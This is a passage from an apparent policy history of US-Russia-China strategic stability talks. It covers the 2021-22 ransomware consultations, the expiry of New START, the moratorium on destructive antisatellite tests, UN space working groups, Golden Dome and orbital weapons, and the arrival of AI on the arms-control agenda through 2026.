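Biden and Putin sent most cyber questions to a different set of officials. In May 2021, criminals had attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, causing fuel shortages on the American East Coast. Two weeks before the Geneva summit, another gang attacked JBS, a large meat processor. American officials suspected that the attackers worked from Russia but did not accuse the Russian government. At the summit, Biden gave Putin a list of infrastructure he wanted to be off limits. The list covered sectors including energy, water, health care and food (VOA, 2021).

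The consultations that followed were between the staffs of the US National Security Council and Russia's Security Council, which the 2013 cyber telephone line had also connected. Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber, led the American side, and Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of the Security Council, led the Russian side. Diplomats and law enforcement officials also took part. Shakirov writes in *Mutual Warning* that the two sides had held four online meetings by mid-July, before the stability dialogue first met.

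A separate channel made sense because the most urgent problem was crime, and solving it required police and prosecutors, who had no role in talks about missile defence. Ryabkov also doubted that cyber belonged in the stability talks. On 28 July he confirmed that the delegations had discussed it there but said they might not continue, according to TASS's *Russia, US launch cybersecurity dialogue, three rounds already held, says diplomat* (2021). He said the two countries lacked the experience to judge whether a binding cyber agreement was worth pursuing.

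The governments still disagreed about the purpose of the channel. The White House called it an experts group on ransomware. Moscow wanted to discuss information security in general, and Ryabkov pressed for talks on attacks against military command systems. Romashkina quotes his argument that the two sides should consider cyber security in terms of its "more direct link" with strategic stability.

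The American officials passed on information about suspects in Russia, after their intelligence agencies had debated how much they could safely reveal. Shakirov reports that Russian investigators found the information incomplete, and that Khramov suspected Washington mainly wanted to show voters it had forced Moscow to act. A Russian diplomat complained to TASS that the United States had not responded to 45 Russian requests about cyberattacks in 2020 and 35 in the first half of 2021. CFR's *Why the United States Should Have Invited Russia* reports that the FBI's deputy director, Paul Abbate, saw "no indication" that autumn that Russia had pursued the gangs.

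On 14 January 2022 Russia's Federal Security Service announced the arrest of 14 people accused of working for REvil, the gang behind the JBS attack, and said it had acted on an American request. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an unnamed official said one of those arrested was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline. The official credited information the two governments had shared through the channel.

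Krebs on Security's *At Request of U.S., Russia Rounds Up 14 REvil Ransomware Affiliates* (2022) reported that many specialists suspected another motive. Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and the arrests might have been an attempt to ease the tension. The American official declined to comment on the Kremlin's motives. Both explanations may be right, since the channel supplied the names and the crisis gave Moscow a reason to use them. Russian courts were still extending the suspects' detention months after the invasion, so the arrests were not just a gesture that Russia dropped when it stopped being useful. Their effect on crime was limited, as researchers saw REvil resume attacks on a reduced scale that summer.

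### One agenda or two

| | Strategic stability dialogue | Cyber consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Wendy Sherman, deputy secretary of state, and Ryabkov | Neuberger and Khramov |
| Main subjects | Nuclear weapons, missile defence, space | Ransomware |
| Meetings | July and September 2021, January 2022 | At least five by early 2022 |
| Result | Two working groups | Shared information and 14 arrests |
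| End | The United States suspended it in February 2022 | The United States closed it in March 2022 |

The separate channel did better in the short run. Its officials could deal with a specific crime without first agreeing on what strategic stability meant, and Russia could arrest hackers without giving up any weapons. If Washington had put ransomware in the stability talks, Moscow could have asked for concessions on missile defence in return.

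Supporters of a single agenda could answer that the separate channel left out the cyber threat most likely to cause a nuclear war. The University of Turku's *U.S.-Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue* identified attacks on nuclear command and control as the main subject the two sets of talks shared. But the American cyber delegation wanted to talk about criminals, and the diplomats in the stability dialogue had missiles and warheads to discuss, so nobody was clearly responsible for discussing such attacks. A joint agenda might also have let Russia offer action against criminal gangs in return for the talks it wanted on command systems.

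It would probably have been better to leave crime with the security councils and give attacks on command systems to the working group on strategic effects. That would have kept police work from being tied to other issues without treating a nuclear danger as a police matter. This arrangement would not have protected the talks from the war either, since the same two governments controlled both channels.

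### The break over Ukraine

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control After the Biden-Putin Summit* describes the dialogue's third meeting, on 10 January 2022, as one about Russian forces near Ukraine and Moscow's demands for security guarantees. It was not the session that the diplomats had planned in September. On 13 January, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Must Elevate Action on Arms Control in Strategic Stability Dialogue* (2022) urged both governments not to let their differences over NATO and Ukraine undermine nuclear arms control.

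The State Department suspended the dialogue within two days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, according to Arms Control Today's *Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain*. The White House also withdrew from the cyber consultations and did not respond to Russian proposals for protecting critical infrastructure. In Newsweek's *Interview by Acting Director of the Department of International Information Security* (2022), the Russian diplomat Artur Lyukmanov blamed Washington for ending a channel that Moscow had considered one of the "bricks" of the stability dialogue.

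In 2022 Washington refused to continue the dialogue because of the war. By 2023 it was offering to discuss nuclear arms control without preconditions, but Moscow, which suspended its participation in New START that year, refused to separate the subject from American support for Ukraine. Behrens explains this refusal as an attempt to use arms control as leverage in the wider relationship. The offer was also easier for Washington to make than for Moscow to accept, because it would have let the United States reduce the nuclear danger from the war while continuing to arm Ukraine.

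### Proposals to protect nuclear command systems

American and Russian specialists outside government had meanwhile been working on the question that the official channels neglected. They began in Moscow in 2019 and held online sessions until the end of 2021. Their proposals appeared in NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), by which time the official talks had stopped. The six proposals asked both governments to:

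1. Stay out of each other's nuclear weapons, command and warning systems, even to spy.
2. Consider separating nuclear systems from conventional ones.
3. Review their own nuclear systems for digital weaknesses.
4. Communicate more openly and quickly in times of tension.
5. Require the person who can order a nuclear strike to approve any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear forces.
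6. Stop threatening a nuclear response to cyberattacks, possibly with an exception for attacks that seriously damage nuclear command or warning systems.

With a ban on spying, technicians would not have to determine whether foreign code in a command network was meant to copy data or disable the system, since either would be a violation. But the code could also belong to a third country, and the specialists admitted that their proposal did not solve that problem.

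The specialists argued that neither government would lose much by giving up this kind of intelligence, since it was unlikely to be decisive. Intelligence agencies would probably disagree. The governments would also have to say which systems were off limits, and some satellites and communications serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A list of protected systems would help an honest rival avoid them, but a dishonest rival could use it to find them. Separating nuclear from conventional systems would shorten the list, but the specialists accepted that full separation would be expensive.

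The approval rule is more practical because each government could adopt it alone. In the United States, only the president could then authorize such an operation. A cyber commander might see a Russian radar network as a useful target, but the president would also have to consider how Moscow would react if its radar screens went blank. Russia could not check whether Washington followed the rule, but would benefit if Washington did.

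The whole package is weak on verification. The specialists conceded that reliable checks might be "even impossible" and recommended confidence-building measures instead. They wanted governments to use the existing cyber hotline within hours of a suspicious incident in a nuclear system. In 2016 the White House sent its first message through that hotline more than three weeks after publicly accusing Russia.

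They also suggested reviving an agreement from 2000 for American and Russian officers to share missile launch data around the clock at a joint centre in Moscow. Such data could help expose a false alarm, including one created by a hacker. The centre never opened, because the governments argued for more than a decade about taxes, legal liability and missile defence. The specialists thought an online version might avoid some of these difficulties and could include China.

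### One meeting with China

The United States had also tried to bring China into such talks. By the summer of 2019, American and Chinese officials had met three times in a separate bilateral exchange on space security. In November 2021 Biden and Xi discussed nuclear risks by video, and Sullivan said afterwards that they had agreed to begin carrying forward talks on strategic stability. Saalman notes that the Chinese account did not use that term. China preferred to discuss the subject among all five recognized nuclear powers or at the United Nations, and had long argued that the United States and Russia should first make deep cuts in their much larger arsenals.

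The United States and China held one round of arms control talks, in November 2023, shortly before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. China then declined to hold another, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. It may also have wanted to avoid Washington's requests for more openness about its growing arsenal, since a smaller nuclear power has more to fear from revealing where its weapons are. Beijing had not been eager for the talks, so it gave up little by stopping them in protest.

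Some contacts continued. According to the Arms Control Association, officials met quietly on the sidelines of international meetings during 2026 to discuss an American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing. Xi's statement before the Shenzhen summit that November did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts.

### The expiry of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. By early 2022 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 23,100 notifications, but inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty's caps on warheads and launchers and its requirement to send notifications ended when it expired. That requirement had been one of the main practical reasons for keeping the NRRC line open, and the 2013 cyber measures depended on the same line.

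Satellites also lost some legal protection when New START ended, because the treaty contained a promise, first made in 1972, not to interfere with the other side's means of verification. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests, still contains a similar promise, but it covers only the means used to check that treaty. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents has no expiry date, but it requires the two governments only to report interference with their warning systems, not to refrain from it.

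## Rules for behaviour in space and the moratorium on destructive antisatellite tests

As the American–Russian agreements that protected satellites lapsed, governments at the United Nations tried another approach. In 2020 Britain proposed that they discuss which actions in space were irresponsible instead of arguing about which objects were weapons. The most definite result so far is a promise not to destroy satellites in missile tests. The United States made it in April 2022, and 37 other states have since made the same promise. Russia, China and India, the only other countries that have carried out such tests, have not.

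### The British resolution of 2020

The UN expert group on space had failed in 2019, and the PPWT, the Russian and Chinese draft treaty against placing weapons in orbit, was no closer to negotiation than in 2008. British diplomats drafted a resolution asking governments to tell the UN Secretary-General which threats to space systems worried them and which actions they considered responsible, irresponsible or threatening. This approach did not need a definition of a weapon. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 7 December 2020 by 164 votes to 12, with 6 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it.

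The change of approach helped its sponsors. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, the United States had often been on the defensive in major Assembly votes on space. It had spent years explaining why it opposed other countries' treaty proposals, but now it and its allies had a proposal of their own.

Under a rule on behaviour, governments would not have to decide whether a spacecraft with a robotic arm was a weapon. The rule could forbid operators from bringing a spacecraft within, say, 50 kilometres of another country's satellite without giving notice. It would apply equally to repair craft and weapons, and tracking radars could detect a breach.

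International law does not expressly oblige states to announce a close approach to another satellite or to keep a distance, according to Raju (2026) in *Space security governance*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In March 2025 some American officials said that five spacecraft, all of them Chinese, had been practising "dogfighting". Raju sees no evidence that they were preparing for combat. That September an American satellite approached a British military one to inspect it, and both governments called the operation a success. The manoeuvres were similar, and the descriptions differed mostly because of who gave them.

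According to *Space Security in Geneva* (Samson and West, 2025), China has argued that UN talks should deal with what is legal or illegal, not with "responsible behaviour". The objection has some merit, because a government can call a rival irresponsible without accepting a legal limit on its own weapons.

In their 2021 replies to the Secretary-General, many governments called debris the most significant threat to the space environment and said that deliberately destroying satellites made it worse. This gave supporters of behaviour-based norms an obvious place to start.

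### Why the altitude of a test matters

A direct-ascent antisatellite missile climbs from the Earth's surface or an aircraft and hits its target without entering orbit. Four countries have destroyed their own satellites this way since 2007. The figures below are rounded, and the debris counts include only pieces that ground radars can track, which in low orbit means those roughly ten centimetres or more across.

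| Country and date | Altitude of the satellite | Trackable debris | How long the debris lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 865 km | More than 3,500 pieces | Most of it was still in orbit 15 years later, and some will stay up for many decades |
| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 175 pieces | All of it fell within two years |
| India, March 2019 | 285 km | About 130 pieces | The last tracked piece fell in 2022 |
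| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | About 1,800 pieces | Most of it fell within about three years |

Debris lasts longer at higher altitudes because there is less air to slow it down. The thin air in low orbit slows a fragment, which sinks into denser air and eventually burns up. A fragment at 250 kilometres usually lasts days or weeks, and one at 500 kilometres lasts years. At 850 kilometres, a fragment can last more than a century.

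The collision also throws some pieces much higher than the satellite was. Their orbits are stretched, so they return to about the altitude of the collision on every circuit. After a low test, these pieces keep passing through denser air and eventually fall. Indian officials expected their debris to be gone in about 45 days, and most of it was, but a few pieces thrown above 1,000 kilometres took three years to fall. After a high test, even the lowest point of the orbit has hardly any air. An active Sun heats the upper atmosphere and makes it expand, which brought the Russian debris down sooner.

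Small pieces are dangerous because of their speed. A one-kilogram fragment that hits a satellite at ten kilometres a second releases about as much energy as twelve kilograms of TNT. The Russian satellite was orbiting above the International Space Station, so its debris had to pass through the station's altitude as it fell. On the day of the test, the seven people on board, two of them Russian, took shelter in their capsules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) counted 16 destructive tests since 1968, which had produced more than 6,300 trackable pieces. The Chinese test accounts for over half of them.

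### What the American pledge forbids

On 18 April 2022, five months after the Russian test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing". The pledge covers only acts that meet every term in that phrase.

| Action | Does the pledge forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Destroying a satellite in a test, with a missile fired from the ground, a ship or an aircraft | Yes, even if the satellite is American |
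| Firing the same missile past a satellite or at an empty point in space | No, because it destroys nothing |
| Destroying a satellite in a test with a weapon already in orbit | No, because the weapon is not direct-ascent |
| Jamming, dazzling or hacking a satellite | No |
| Testing an interceptor against a ballistic missile | No, because the target is not a satellite |
| Building and deploying antisatellite missiles | No |
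| Shooting down an enemy's satellite in a war | No, because this is not a test |

The word "testing" may leave another gap. A government that had made the pledge could destroy a failing satellite on safety grounds, as the United States did in 2008, and say it had not conducted a test.

The pledge is also easy to abandon, since no American law requires it. In December 2022 Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Ted Lieu introduced resolutions supporting the UN vote on tests, but Congress let them lapse. *Golden Dome*, an October 2026 article from Australia's Lowy Institute, a research institute, found no later bill to make the pledge binding. In 1985 Congress did bar tests against objects in space for as long as Moscow also refrained, but the following year President Reagan threatened to veto a bill that kept the ban.

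### 155 votes and 38 pledges

The United States took the idea to the General Assembly that autumn. The First Committee adopted its first resolution calling for a ban on destructive tests (Foye and Hernández, 2022, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*). On 7 December the full Assembly approved the text by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained (SpaceNews, 2023).

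The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) calls on all states "to commit not to conduct" such tests. This is a recommendation, so a state that voted for it still has to make its own pledge. The resolution calls the commitment "an urgent, initial measure" and suggests that further moratoriums could contribute to a binding agreement. It also recognizes that other kinds of antisatellite weapon might do similar damage.

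Canada was the first to follow the United States, in May 2022. By October 2023, 37 states had made the commitment, including the United States, according to *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023), a study by the Secure World Foundation, an American organization that monitors space security. In 2024 the United States told a UN committee that the total was 38. The Lowy Institute still counted about three dozen in October 2026, so the number seems to have hardly changed.

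At least 117 of the states that voted for the resolution have therefore not made the pledge it calls for. Most of them have no missile that could reach a satellite, so they may see little point in promising not to use one. But their pledges would matter because, like their votes, they would be evidence that most countries regard destructive antisatellite tests as unacceptable.

### How much the promise is worth

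Critics of the pledge point out that the United States gave up very little by making it. American forces had not destroyed a satellite with a missile for 14 years. The Defense Department strongly supported the moratorium because debris interferes with American operations in space, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

The United States also kept the ability to shoot down satellites with missile defence interceptors, as it had done in 2008. Matt Korda and Nivedita Raju explain the overlap between missiles and antisatellite weapons in the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026). A missile that can carry a payload 2,000 kilometres across the Earth can lift it about 1,000 kilometres straight up. The height is half the range because, ignoring air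 resistance and the Earth's curvature, a missile launched at speed *v* travels at most *v*²/*g* along the ground and climbs at most *v*²/2*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

A satellite can be an easier target than a missile. It follows a predictable path, so the attacker can choose when to strike, whereas a missile may arrive without warning and surrounded by decoys. American crews can therefore practise much of what they would need to attack a satellite during missile defence tests, which the pledge allows.

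But the same reasoning undermines the case for staying out. Russia, China and India also develop missile defences, so they could keep much of the same ability without breaking up satellites. Korda and Raju conclude that destructive tests have limited military value and that states should commit to banning them. A military planner might reply that a weapon is hard to trust until it has destroyed a target. That would justify a country's first test, but all four countries concerned have already carried one out.

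The Lowy Institute's article makes the broader criticism that each side offers binding rules only where it gives up little that it values. That was also true of the PPWT, but the pledge can still be useful. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 partly because neither wanted any there, and that rule has been useful for almost sixty years.

The pledge covers only destructive tests, so it does not address the attacks on satellite services that have harmed civilians. Samson and West mention the 2022 cyberattack on the Viasat satellite network, which cut off tens of thousands of customers across Europe and disrupted German wind farms. They also mention interference with GPS signals, which has affected airliners in South Korea.

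Debris is still a good place to begin, because the fragments of a destroyed satellite endanger every country's spacecraft, including those of countries outside the conflict, while a jammer does no further harm once its operator switches it off. Focusing on destructive tests therefore gave the sponsors something close to a common interest. It also made the promise least relevant to war, when a government that wants to blind its enemy is more likely to use a jammer first.

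Of the 38 states that have made the pledge, only the United States has ever destroyed a satellite with a missile. The pledge therefore restrains only one of the four countries that have done so, and probably the one least likely to do it again. Russia and China say they want binding rules for space, but they voted against this voluntary one. Some delegates at the UN have objected that a rule about testing does not cover the development, deployment or use of weapons, or weapons based in space. A government might want more than the moratorium for that reason, but the objection does not justify refusing it in the meantime.

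Supporters have two main answers. One is that anyone with a good radar can detect a breach. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", and the Russian test supports this. The US Space Command counted more than 1,500 pieces of debris on the first day, and other governments and private companies could track it too.

The other answer is that a narrow rule can spread to more states and more kinds of conduct. Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, welcomed the pledge as a new way to promote norms. By November 2023, 26 aerospace companies had signed a statement against destructive tests (Space.com, *26 aerospace companies sign statement against destructive anti-satellite tests*). In 2022 the State Department said that the resolution could eventually lead to negotiations on a binding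 limit (SpacePolicyOnline, *U.S.-Led ASAT Test Moratorium Gains Ground*).

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Like the moratorium, it covered only the tests whose effects spread furthest, and it still allowed underground explosions. France and China never signed it, but they too stopped testing in the atmosphere, France in 1974 and China in 1980. The moratorium is in a weaker position, however, because the treaty bound both superpowers from the start, while only one of the main rivals has accepted the moratorium.

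No country is known to have carried out a destructive missile test against a satellite since November 2021. These five years are weak evidence that the moratorium works, because eleven years passed between the American test of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019, before any country had pledged not to test. A government that decided against a test because of the moratorium would probably not announce it, so the moratorium's effect on countries that have not joined it is unknown.

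### Two groups and a veto

The General Assembly had meanwhile set up an open-ended working group (OEWG) to turn the British idea into recommendations. It first met in May 2022, three weeks after Harris's announcement, and ended in September 2023 without an agreed report, largely because Russia objected. Many states proposed norms during the sessions, but the group adopted none of them.

Russia was more interested in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that the Assembly set up to consider binding measures. The experts met in 2023 and 2024 under an Egyptian chairman, Bassem Hassan. In August 2024 they agreed on a report, which the previous group had failed to do in 2019. According to the Secure World Foundation, the report also included a section on transparency and confidence-building measures. The experts had not started any negotiations.

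Between the two groups' final meetings, the dispute reached the Security Council. In February 2024 American officials disclosed that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Moscow denied. The American test of 1962 had shown that such an explosion would damage satellites indiscriminately. The United States and Japan drafted a resolution urging states to respect the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and not to develop any for deployment there.

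On 24 April, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted for the draft and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. Russia and China had wanted to add a call to keep weapons of every kind out of space. Their amendment received seven votes, two fewer than it needed, and a separate Russian draft failed by the same margin in May.

Russia said it vetoed the draft because the text was too narrow, much like the objection to the test moratorium. The argument was weaker here because the draft restated a ban that Russia had accepted in 1967, and voting for it would not have stopped Moscow from seeking a wider one. The United States would not support a call against all weapons in space. The two governments had disagreed in much the same way since 1981.

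### The merged working group

In late 2023 the Assembly created two further working groups, one for norms and one for a binding agreement. Cyber diplomats had already seen the drawbacks of having two groups on one subject, and Brazil and Egypt led an effort to merge the space groups before they met. The result was a single OEWG on "the prevention of an arms race in outer space in all its aspects", which is to meet twice a year from 2025 to 2028. *Open in Name Only* (West, 2025) reports that 174 states supported it.

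Members spent the first session, in April 2025, arguing about the agenda. Russia objected to the draft and refused to treat the meeting as substantive until members had settled every point of organization. Some members would not adopt an agenda without a programme of work, although the programme was supposed to follow from the agenda. At least one state seemed unwilling to list voluntary norms at all. By the end of the week, members had not agreed on an agenda, a programme or rules for outside observers.

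In July 2025 the members worked around this by dividing the programme into one track for possible legal obligations and another for voluntary measures, with many of the same subjects in both. Delegations can therefore discuss a treaty against destroying satellites in the first track and a pledge in the second. Samson and West accept that this risks duplication but think it kept both camps in the talks. Observers needed advance approval, and an unnamed state blocked a research centre at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university.

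The delegates also disagreed about the law of war. Russia suggested that the Outer Space Treaty's article on international law applied only in peacetime, which would exclude the rules that protect civilians in war. Italy answered that applying those rules to space does not make the use of force there legitimate. Cuba and the United States had argued over the same point in the 2017 cyber talks. The dispute has practical consequences in space, where armies rent capacity on commercial satellites that also serve hospitals and banks. Russia and Iran said that such satellites could be legitimate targets. Few governments disputed this, but Britain, Austria and Canada pointed out that an attacker would still have to weigh the harm to civilians.

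The group met for the third time from 6 to 10 July 2026. Korda and Raju found the exchanges more constructive than in earlier sessions. Some states called for a ban on destructive tests, and some of them wanted it legally binding. Others thought a focus on testing was too narrow. The American delegate called the Outer Space Treaty "essential and sufficient" and dismissed bans on technologies as unworkable. The United States offered seven proposals for responsible behaviour, but the Lowy Institute noted that none of them mentioned the country's own pledge on tests.

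The omission suggests that Washington had lost interest in its most successful idea. The Trump administration has not withdrawn the pledge, but it has little enthusiasm for new rules. In May 2025 a Pentagon official warned Congress against "unworkable and disingenuous treaties or standards" that would limit American freedom of action. The group's fourth session, planned for November 2026, is halfway through its mandate.

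The United States has also taken a harder line in the First Committee. In October 2025 it told the committee that the UN should move beyond its "narrow focus" on binding measures against placing weapons in space. Only the United States and Israel voted against the annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space, and Ukraine abstained. Washington objected mainly because the resolution mentioned the PPWT. It had given a similar reason for voting no in 2018, during Trump's first term, so the vote was a return to an earlier policy. But the United States lost some of the advantage it had gained since 2020, while Russia and China were voting against popular resolutions.

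### Golden Dome

The American missile defence plan strained the talks more. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a system to defend the whole country against air and missile attacks, including those by Russia and China. Earlier American defences were meant mainly to counter small arsenals such as North Korea's. The new system, later renamed Golden Dome, is to include interceptors in orbit, which the United States had last pursued seriously under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) of the 1980s.

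A missile defence in space needs many interceptors because they do not stay in one place as they orbit. Suppose an interceptor can hit any missile within 1,000 kilometres during the few minutes when the missile's engines are burning. Each interceptor then covers about 3 million of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, or one part in 160. To have ten interceptors within reach of a launch site at any time, the United States would need about 1,600, spread evenly around the Earth. If the enemy built more missiles at the same site, the number of interceptors would have to rise in proportion.

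This makes the system expensive. The Pentagon expects Golden Dome to cost about $185 billion over its first ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). The Space Force has committed $3.2 billion to twelve companies for parts of the system and hopes for a first test in 2028.

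Russia and China fear Golden Dome for the same reason Moscow feared SDI. In May 2025 they jointly accused Washington of turning space into "an arena for armed confrontation". A Russian official had already said that the plan ended the prospect of strategic arms cuts and that Russia might have to enlarge its arsenal. Raju is cautious about this threat because both countries were modernizing their nuclear forces before Trump's order, but expects Golden Dome to make strategic stability talks harder.

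Golden Dome also puts supporters of responsible behaviour in an awkward position, because other states may regard the whole network as an antisatellite weapon. Most American allies took no public position on it in 2025. The exception was Canada, the first country to copy the American test pledge. Its defence minister said Canada should join Golden Dome. Delegates in Geneva that July did not mention the plan by name, although it was the most important space weapons programme any government had announced.

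### Weapons in orbit

On 14 September 2026 US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said the United States "now has on-orbit space control weapons". No American official had publicly said this before. Meink would not describe the weapons, and told an interviewer he had chosen the phrase carefully. A Space Force spokesperson said commanders could use the weapons for "offensive and defensive purposes", according to ABC News' *Air Force secretary acknowledges the US has weapons in space* (2026).

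Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation guessed in Smith (2026), *Meink*, that the weapons might be jammers, which Russia and China also have in orbit. She thought Meink might be trying to deter China, but worried that the announcement would give Beijing and Moscow an excuse for their own programmes. China responded by warning of an arms race in space.

About six weeks later, in late October, the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile that China had launched from Earth, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. Chinese state media had described the satellite's mission as research on the space environment. Reuters could not establish whether the projectile hit the missile. Two of its sources said that American officials also regard the weapon as a threat to satellites. Reuters first reported the test on 1 December. When asked about it, Trump said, "We test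 weapons in space."

On 5 December Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, publicly confirmed the test and called it the first use of a weapon from space. His claim overstates the test's novelty. The Soviet Union tested exploding satellites in orbit from 1968, and the US Space Command accused Russia of firing a projectile from a satellite in July 2020. The apparent attempt to hit a missile from orbit was new, and Golden Dome's interceptors are supposed to do the same thing.

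Meink, speaking at the same event, repeated that the United States had tested weapons in space but again declined to say what kind. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test From America's Top Commander* (Altman, 2026) quotes him explaining that Washington had long restricted its development of space weapons to discourage others. Meink said it would be "irresponsible" not to prepare a defence after decades of Chinese tests. A Chinese official could make the same argument about Golden Dome, since the order for orbital interceptors came 21 months before the Chinese test.

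None of this is known to have broken the moratorium. China never joined it, and the 2022 resolution is not binding. The October test would have fallen outside the pledge anyway, because the weapon was already in orbit and its apparent target was a missile. The American weapons that Meink described are also in orbit, and possessing them is not a test. The undisclosed American tests would have broken the pledge only if a missile launched from the Earth or an aircraft had destroyed a satellite. That would have left debris for other countries to find, and none has reported any. Golden Dome would not break the pledge even if one of its orbiting interceptors destroyed a satellite in a test.

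A country can therefore keep to the moratorium while developing weapons that could do the same damage. Governments could close this gap by extending the moratorium to any test that destroys an object in orbit, whatever the weapon and wherever it is fired from. They would still not need to define a weapon, and debris would still reveal a breach. But the extended rule would not have covered the Chinese test if the projectile was aimed only at a missile, and it would not cover jammers.

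A ban on firing any projectile from a satellite would have covered the Chinese test, but it would be much harder to police. The Russian test of 2021 was obvious within hours, whereas the Chinese one became public only after a month. Paparo said that China had tried to hide it behind a launch from the ground, but he did not make clear whether the ground-launched missile was a target or just a disguise. Radar data from LeoLabs, a private company, showed small changes in the satellite's altitude around the time of the test, and another company photographed what it took to be movable thrusters. A rival could infer from those observations that the satellite could manoeuvre, but it was American officials who identified it as a weapon, citing evidence they have not published.

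## Artificial intelligence reaches the agenda, 2021–2026

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018, recommended that the United States raise AI's effect on crises in its existing strategic stability dialogue with Russia and start an equivalent one with China. The dialogue with Russia collapsed within a year. The United States and China held one official meeting on AI in 2024, and in 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trade negotiators have run the new talks so far, and by early December neither government had explained how the channel would work.

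### Early proposals and promises

The commission also urged Washington to declare that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Moscow and Beijing to do the same. It accepted that nobody could verify such promises but thought they might still be stabilizing. Also in 2021, the Center for a New American Security's *AI and International Stability* suggested rules for encounters between autonomous weapons, modelled on the rules the American and Soviet navies agreed for their ships in 1972. They might, for example, keep an uncrewed boat a set distance from another country's warship, so that the warship's captain would not mistake a software fault for an attack.

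AI never got a meeting of its own in the American–Russian dialogue. In the summer of 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and of actions critical to "informing" those decisions. The second commitment is harder to keep. Suppose warning software indicates that forty missiles are on their way, and a president has ten minutes to respond. A human would still give the order, but almost all of the president's information about the attack would have come from the software.

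### Geneva, Lima and a two-year gap

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, the same month as their officials' only round of nuclear arms control talks. The AI meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the two delegations seem to have come for different purposes. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

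Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* traces the mismatch to different aims. Beijing saw the talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations, like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risks. Accounts of the subject also differ. Brookings describes a meeting about military uses of AI, while Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) lists technological risks and global governance. The delegations announced no agreed measure.

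In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define human control or provide a way to verify it, and their wording did not cover the warning systems that inform the decision.

No second round followed. According to Fudan University's analysis, it was never put on the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks while the technology advanced so fast.

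### The vote at the United Nations

In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. Nuclear powers have often opposed resolutions in which states without nuclear weapons tell them how to manage their arsenals, and this probably explains the American vote better than opposition to human control does. The United States had promised human control in 2022 and affirmed it with China in 2024.

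In the spring of 2026, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include nearly every state and all five recognized nuclear powers, had another opportunity to agree on text about AI. They hold a conference about every five years to review how the treaty is working, and they adopt their conclusions by consensus. The 2026 conference, like those of 2015 and 2022, failed to agree on a final document, so it produced no agreed text on AI for the nuclear powers to build on.

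### The Beijing summit and the trade negotiators

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

One reason for the renewed interest was a model called Mythos. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the American company Anthropic had withheld it from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Washington and Beijing would set up a "protocol" to keep such models away from "non-state actors". According to Fudan University's analysis, this moved the discussion from military competition between the two countries to a threat they shared.

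Focusing on the shared threat from terrorists and criminals made the talks easier to start, since neither government had to give anything up to oppose them. But this focus left out how the two countries' own armed forces would use AI, which was the question that had brought AI into strategic stability discussions.

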